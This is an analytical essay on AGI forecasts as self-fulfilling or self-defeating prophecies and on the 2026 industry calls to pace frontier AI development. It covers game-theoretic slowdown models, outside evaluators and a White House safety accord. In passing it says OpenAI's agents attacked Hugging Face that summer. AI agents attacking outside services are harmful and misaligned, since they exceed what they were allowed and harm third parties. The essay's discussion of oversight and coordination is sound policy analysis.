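Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) gives a more hostile account in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. He uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time. These promises are nearly impossible to check now, so nobody can be disappointed yet, and money and attention keep coming.

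In his account, uncertainty keeps the process going. The vagueness of "general" lets each investor imagine a different product. Doubt about dates makes AGI seem close enough to be urgent but too distant for anyone to be held accountable. Venture capital funds expect most of their bets to fail and a few to return enormous sums, so they have reason to reward the founders who promise the most. Warnings of catastrophe also help by making the technology seem powerful and its builders indispensable.

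This fits some statements well, notably Altman's undated "eve of the singularity", but it fits others badly, such as Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code, which had a deadline that critics held him to. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, but one of his examples is a forecast that has not receded. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and Hassabis's range in October 2026 began in late 2028.

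Belsunces Gonçalves's method is a larger weakness. He selected and interpreted statements by AGI's promoters, but he did not compare investors who believed the promises with investors who didn't, or AGI with a technology that attracted money without such promises. He also counts both optimism and alarm as hype, so it is hard to see what a developer could say about AGI that would count against the theory. His paper explains well why vague promises are convenient, but it doesn't show that they brought in the money.

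#### The case that progress leads

The opposing view is that investors pay for what they can measure. Sarma and colleagues set out much of the case for it. Scaling laws have held as developers increased computing power by several orders of magnitude. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Customers are also paying, and Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly that, by the earlier arithmetic, the company could have signed its long computing contracts expecting only that demand would keep growing.

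This seems the better explanation of most of the spending in 2026, but it is weaker for the early years. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, there was no ChatGPT and almost no revenue, so the investment depended on belief in results that did not yet exist. The two companies also wrote AGI into their agreement.

Progress and belief are also hard to separate because progress depends on belief. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and people had to decide to pay for that. Anyone who extends the trend by three years is assuming that developers will use 64 to 216 times as much computation to train a model. Amodei's forecast of powerful AI within "a year or two" explicitly depends on the scaling laws holding. It also depends, less explicitly, on investors continuing to pay for the chips. If they stopped because they doubted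 him, he would be wrong about the date even if he was right about the laws.

### When a forecast defeats itself

Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes people's behaviour so much that the predicted event doesn't happen. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles had this effect by encouraging an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

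The example of the ten investors shows how this might happen with AI. A forecast that raises their confidence in each other from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the project worth 1.47 to each of them. Suppose the same forecast alarms the government, and the investors now see some chance that the government will halt the project and leave them with nothing. Once that chance passes about 32%, the average return falls below 1 and nobody invests, so the speaker would have done better to say less. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that a dramatic account of AI's future may provoke regulation that changes the path it describes.

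The fall in chip makers' shares after the US elections of November 2026 suggests that investors already treat this as a risk. But no government has yet stopped a frontier developer from building a model because of a forecast. When American authorities intervened against Anthropic in June 2026, they were responding to a finished model. The European Commission used its forecast of human-level AI to argue for more computing power.

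Developers' own caution could have the same effect. Anthropic originally committed not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. Under that commitment, progress as fast as Amodei expected could have led his company to pause and miss the dates he forecast. By dropping the commitment, Anthropic made its forecasts less likely to be self-defeating.

A forecast of a capability can come true even if the predicted harm does not follow. This may happen with Amodei's 2023 warning about AI and biological weapons, since Anthropic later tightened its safeguards against such use. If no attack ever occurs, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was exaggerated or people acted on it. Forecasters whose warnings prevent harm therefore tend to look wrong afterwards and score badly on a simple count of hits and misses.

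### How to tell belief from progress

Forecasts, better models and rising revenue have all pushed total spending in the same direction since 2022, so total spending can't show whether forecasts come true because people believe them. Periods when these three diverge would be more useful evidence.

| What to look at | If investors follow forecasts | If investors follow progress | Evidence by December 2026 |
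|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Many stand partly idle | Customers fill them quickly | Anthropic ran short of capacity |
| A prominent forecast with no new model or sales figures | Companies raise their spending plans | Plans barely change | Market studies mostly use dates of model releases |
| Disappointing models or sales while executives' forecasts stay the same | Plans hold | Companies cut them | No clear case with falling sales |
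| Which companies spend the most for their size | Those whose returns depend on others investing too | Those with paying AI customers | Nobody seems to have measured it |

Even a full data centre doesn't show why it was built, because the developer may have built it on faith and been lucky. Records made at the time of the decision would be better evidence. If a lender justified a loan in an internal memo by citing a customer's signed orders, a forecast of AGI probably played little part, whereas belief played more of a part if the loan could be repaid only with revenue several times larger than any the borrower had earned. Guarantees also help show how much lenders relied on a forecast. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt behind one of Anthropic's supplies of chips, so the lenders did not have to rely on Anthropic's success alone, let alone on its forecasts.

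An experiment could isolate the effect of investors' beliefs about one another. Researchers could show one group of professional investors a forecast in private, then show a second group the same forecast and tell them that every other participant had seen it. Both groups would then choose whether to fund a project that needs many backers. Both would have the same information about the technology, so if the second group invested more, the difference would come from what its members expected of each other. Researchers could get similar evidence outside the laboratory by asking investors when AGI will arrive and when other investors think it will, though forecasting surveys usually include only the first question.

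## Can shared warnings coordinate a slowdown?

A widely heard forecast can bring investors into a project because each expects the others to join. In 2026 people at the leading AI companies tried to use the same effect to slow AI development, warning publicly that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could control it. Some hoped that companies would hold back together once each had heard the others' warnings.

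In June, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still waiting for others to act. Anthropic wrote on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

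### From the July statement to 12 September

In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise anything themselves. The signatories include senior people at four competing companies: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

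Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He said "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry has common safety standards, which is both a forecast about his competitors and a wish. He also said that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards.

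A competitor could also find reasons to hurry in the same essay. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this a circular argument that OpenAI had not resolved.

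Amodei published his call for a slower pace at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports three replies that day. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace frontier work. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

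| Date | Speaker | What the speaker offered | Condition | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,386 employees | Nothing themselves; a request to Washington | US support for an international effort | Whether the government acted |
| 6 September | Pachocki | OpenAI will withhold further scaling | "As needed", in OpenAI's judgment | Little |
| 12 September | Amodei | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | None | Whether they arrive and what they publish |
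| 12 September | Amodei | Limits on the pace of progress | Industry coordination with government support | Nothing yet |
| 12 September and after | Altman | The same access for evaluators at OpenAI | None | As at Anthropic |
| 12 September | Musk, Hassabis | Agreement with Amodei | None stated | Nothing |

The only firm promise was therefore about inspection rather than speed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. These outside evaluators would have employee-like access, as bank supervisors do at some banks. He admitted that Anthropic's own reports could not replace this outside check, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called that line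 the essay's most important concession.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis were clearly answering Amodei's essay, but it may not have changed their minds. Altman had told Fortune the day before that safety work was a reason to delay OpenAI's stock market listing. They had all seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning about human extinction. The US midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were calling for action. Berkowitz suggested that public restraint might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

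### What a public statement adds to private worry

Two developers might each prefer to go slowly if the other does, as the two countries did in RAND's model when the shared cost of racing was 25. There, a country did best to hold a steady pace if it thought its rival was at least 64% likely to do the same.

Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI is worried enough to slow down if it feels safe doing so. Anthropic also thinks that if OpenAI is worried, there is a 70% chance it knows Anthropic is worried too. A worried OpenAI that doesn't know this will expect Anthropic to race, and will race as well. Anthropic therefore estimates a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) that OpenAI will slow down, decides this is too low to risk slowing down itself, and races. OpenAI reasons the same way, so both race although both would rather not.

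If each announces its worry where the other can see it, the 70% becomes 100%, even if neither learns anything about how sincere the other is. Each then sees an 80% chance of restraint, and both can slow down. The announcements have become what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

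Signing a warning together may also avoid a problem in Ding's model, where a developer that warns alone may reveal that it is ahead and so cause a rival to accelerate. Rivals can learn little about which company is leading from a text signed by employees of competing companies.

But developers can easily say things they don't mean, and the example depends on the 80% figure. If the two developers trust each other's sincerity only 60% of the time, common knowledge of their statements does not bring either of them to 64%.

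A public statement would also fail if each company did better by racing whatever its rival did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the companies' position this way. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin also called it a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even with that assurance. If Martin is right that an assurance would help, the companies are closer to the case where each copies the other, and public statements have some chance of working.

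It is also unclear what Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis agreed to, so they can all know that they endorsed a slower pace without knowing whether any of them is exceeding it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who interpreted it as not attaching a rocket engine to a car, as opposed to braking. Another commenter there supported the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit.

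### When competitors can hide their progress

Twelve days after Amodei's essay, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*.

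If the risk above the safe level is a constant yearly rate *λ*, two thresholds determine the outcome. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) a year. If *λ* is smaller than that, both firms are better off racing, and no agreement to pace can last. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth a year. If *λ* is larger than that, the firm is still better off slowing down, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable.

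With invented values of *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, and firms discounting future profits at 25% a year, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 26%. The thresholds are yearly risks of 10% and 25%. At risks between these, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can secure that gain by slowing down alone, because the other may pass it. A believable public statement could make a difference here by changing what each firm expects the other to do.

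The firms can sustain an agreed pace if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other exceed it. This threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. In the second version of the model, a firm learns what its rival has built only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can race undetected during the lag, and it keeps the lead it gains because its rival can then only match its speed. When *g* is 0.5, a six-month lag gives the cheater a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

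With the same invented numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag that an agreement can survive.

| Yearly risk above the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None; the firms race |
| 11% | 5 months |
| 12% | 11 months |
| 15% | 28 months |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

If the risk is 11%, two developers can sustain an agreed pace when they keep new models private for three months, but not when they do so for six. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators would help by shortening this delay, so Amodei's first step has a use beyond checking safety.

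That works only if evaluators promptly publish what they learn about unreleased models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it could not veto reports by the METR staff it had admitted but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. According to the model, such delays are harmful. However, METR's November report let competitors know within weeks that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, even though Anthropic had removed most of the detail.

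The model gives some reasons to doubt that warnings will slow a race. In the version with hidden progress, joint racing is stable at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it. Firms already beyond the safe level also won't always wait. At a risk of 12%, two equally advanced firms would pause only if safety knowledge could catch up within about seven months, because otherwise they would earn more by racing on and accepting the danger. A warning that safety is years behind could therefore push such firms towards racing. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind also races until it catches up, so the leaders' restraint would not slow a company in third place.

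The firms in this model may be more selfish than real ones. They count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. But the model also makes pacing too easy by assuming that both firms know the safe level. Real developers disagree about it, so a company could exceed an agreed pace and sincerely deny it.

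### What governments did next

The call reached the UN General Assembly nine days later. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

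Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the speeches but wanted licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. On 28 September the institute responded to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by heads of state, by urging immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. The speeches, the joint statement and the institute's proposals were not binding on developers.

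On 29 September, the White House announced its own response, a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Washington was considering whether to give it legal force, Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

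In early December the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the accord. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

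These deadlines make the accord easier to check than anything the chief executives said on 12 September. By New Year, outsiders will know whether each company has an auditor, but they may not know whether the auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. Her company sells such assessments, though, and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The accord puts the companies under closer inspection but, as far as these reports show, doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI.

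### Did any developer slow down?

Released models show no sign of a slowdown. On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Two days later, Epoch AI reported that the model had set a record of 174 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate it would have risen 2.6 points in the 67 days between the two releases, but it rose five. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI found roughly level with Fable 5.2.

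A single interval can't establish a trend, and both companies had probably begun work on these models before 12 September. Without the calls for restraint, they might have released the models even sooner or made them more capable. But a developer that wanted to show it was slowing down could have held back a finished model, and neither company did so for a noticeable length of time.

Developers have reported two delays in training. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face and before the September call. Anthropic announced the other delay on 30 November. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026)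 reports Amodei saying that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at twice its earlier pace. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. At the bottom of METR's range (1.1 times the old pace), they would bring about 51 weeks' worth, slightly less than a normal year. The real loss is smaller because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

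Anthropic's delay of a huge training run is still the most concrete result of the September call. The newly listed company lost time against its competitors and did not make the delay conditional on what anyone else did. But Anthropic had also been short of computing power, so the delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. No matching delay at Google, Meta, OpenAI or SpaceX has become public since the call. Competitors may yet copy Anthropic's delay, but the data available in early December don't show whether any of them intends to.

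### Do the companies gain from their own warnings?

Jensen Huang, whose company would lose chip sales in a slowdown, rejected the warnings, telling CBS in September that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said the people spreading such fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he did not know what the reasons were. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, also reports his guess that one reason was that the companies wanted relief from existing laws rather than more laws.

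That charge doesn't fit Amodei's proposals well. In November he asked for legislation that included risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and the power to block models whose safety had not kept up. He wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Huang has a better case on antitrust law, since Amodei's September essay said some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

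Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more careful objection. He was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, preparing to list its shares, and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone else slows down. Both men say they want rules from outside the industry, so they differ mainly over how much influence the companies should have in writing them.

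Other critics doubted the danger itself. In June, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", as Scientific American reported. METR's November report has since supported the claim that progress is accelerating, but it doesn't settle how dangerous that is.

On 12 September David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Eleven weeks later Anthropic had partly met this test with its training delay, while OpenAI had released another frontier model. Failing the test would not prove bad faith, because a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, as Anthropic's condition in June showed.

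Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the danger is greater than Amodei admits. Amodei argues that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that competitors copy the speed as well as the safety practices, and that the practices are not good enough to justify the speed. On this view the warnings are sincere, but Anthropic's lead undermines them.

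### Restraint or collusion?

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, because cartels also work by holding back output. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slow pace because each would race if the other cheated, just as price-fixing firms keep prices high because each would start a price war if the other cheated. Pacing also raises both firms' profits. The model contains no customers, so it can't show whether the public gains more from avoiding a disaster than it loses from slower progress and weaker competition.

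The risk of collusion depends on what the companies agree to do. Letting evaluators into their offices doesn't restrict any company's output. A shared safety test lets a company that passes keep moving quickly, though an expensive test could keep small competitors out. A limit on how quickly companies may train new models is the hardest case, because it would protect whichever company is ahead when the limit begins. Amodei leaves such limits to coordination with government support, which lets someone other than the companies decide whether the benefits of a limit outweigh its harms. Government involvement also gives the companies a reason to lobby over where the limit is set.

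An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Trump refused because of the same concern, posting "Whoever wins AI, WINS". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the effort "works only if it is done internationally". But Trump and Xi have not agreed on anything about the pace of development.

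Amodei accepts this limit, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is six months, his reasoning allows a delay of at most six months, so gaining an extra year or two would require a longer lead or China's cooperation.

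He suggested approaching China in stages, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing models before release, and finally a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. Those treaties required each side to be able to count the other's missiles, and an AI speed limit would need a similar way to check training runs inside private data centres.
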